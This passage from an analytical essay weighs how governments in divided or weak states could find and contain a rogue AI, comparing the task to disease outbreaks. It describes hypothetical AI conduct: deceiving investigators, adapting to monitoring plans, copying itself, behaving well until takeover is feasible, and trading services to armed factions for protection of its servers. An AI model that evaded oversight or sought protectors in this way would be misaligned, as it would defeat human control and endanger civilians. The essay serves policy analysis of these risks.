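Suppose the AI would cause $1 billion of harm and either measure below has an even chance of stopping it. Searching one building costs $100,000, so it is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 0.02 percent chance of being real. Shutting down a national network costs $50 million, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10 percent. If one alarm in 1,000 is real, the government should search the building and leave the network on.

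The result depends heavily on H, the harm the AI threatens. If H were $1 trillion, the threshold for the shutdown would fall to 0.01 percent, and a government could justify a blackout on almost any rumour. Gruetzemacher would require very strong verification before any large-scale power cut, which a degraded state is poorly equipped to provide. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher's alternative is the circuit breaker, an automatic cut-off that operators can quickly reset, so a false alarm does much less damage.

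A network shutdown also deprives the people who order it of information, because it stops residents from reporting anything strange and blocks warnings from abroad. It interrupts payments for food and medicine as well. In a civil war, a commander could cite a rogue AI as an excuse for a blackout that serves a political purpose. Sudan's rival authorities may already cut phone service to deny each other income.

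### How an AI differs from a disease

A rogue AI could take much longer to find than a disease outbreak. A virus evolves without regard to investigators' plans, but an AI that learned of those plans might change its behaviour in response, so a monitoring system that worked last year might fail this year even with the same staff. Hackers who hide from their victims, as they did in Ukraine and Albania, are a closer comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception and the ability to create and maintain copies among the capabilities that could enable loss of control.

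The neighbours may also have less to report about an AI than about an illness. In Karnofsky's scenario, AI systems mostly behave well until they have a real chance of success.

That scenario requires a discipline that current systems seem to lack. O'Neil (2026), in *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*, points out that AI agents make mistakes all the time and keep breaking into things while pursuing goals people gave them. These mistakes and break-ins do damage, but they also give defenders a chance to notice the AI. An AI that relies on rented computers also has a weakness that a virus lacks, because the company renting them out can close its account.

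In a divided country, the most important difference between a misaligned AI and an Ebola outbreak may be that some people could be loyal to the AI. Hardly anyone wants to keep an outbreak going, but an armed faction might protect an AI that earned it money, flew its drones or broke into its enemy's networks. Karnofsky suggests AI systems might make a deal with a government in return for help. The faction's police could then know exactly where the servers were and guard them, as the Taliban's police may do for foreign militants.

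Outsiders would have trouble putting pressure on such a partnership. Generous and colleagues warn that sanctions, legal liability and even force may not deter a powerful rogue AI. These measures could still deter its human protectors, though the RSF kept fighting despite years of foreign pressure. The faction's enemies would have good reason to allege such an arrangement whether or not it existed, and a satellite image of the building could not show whether the claim was true.
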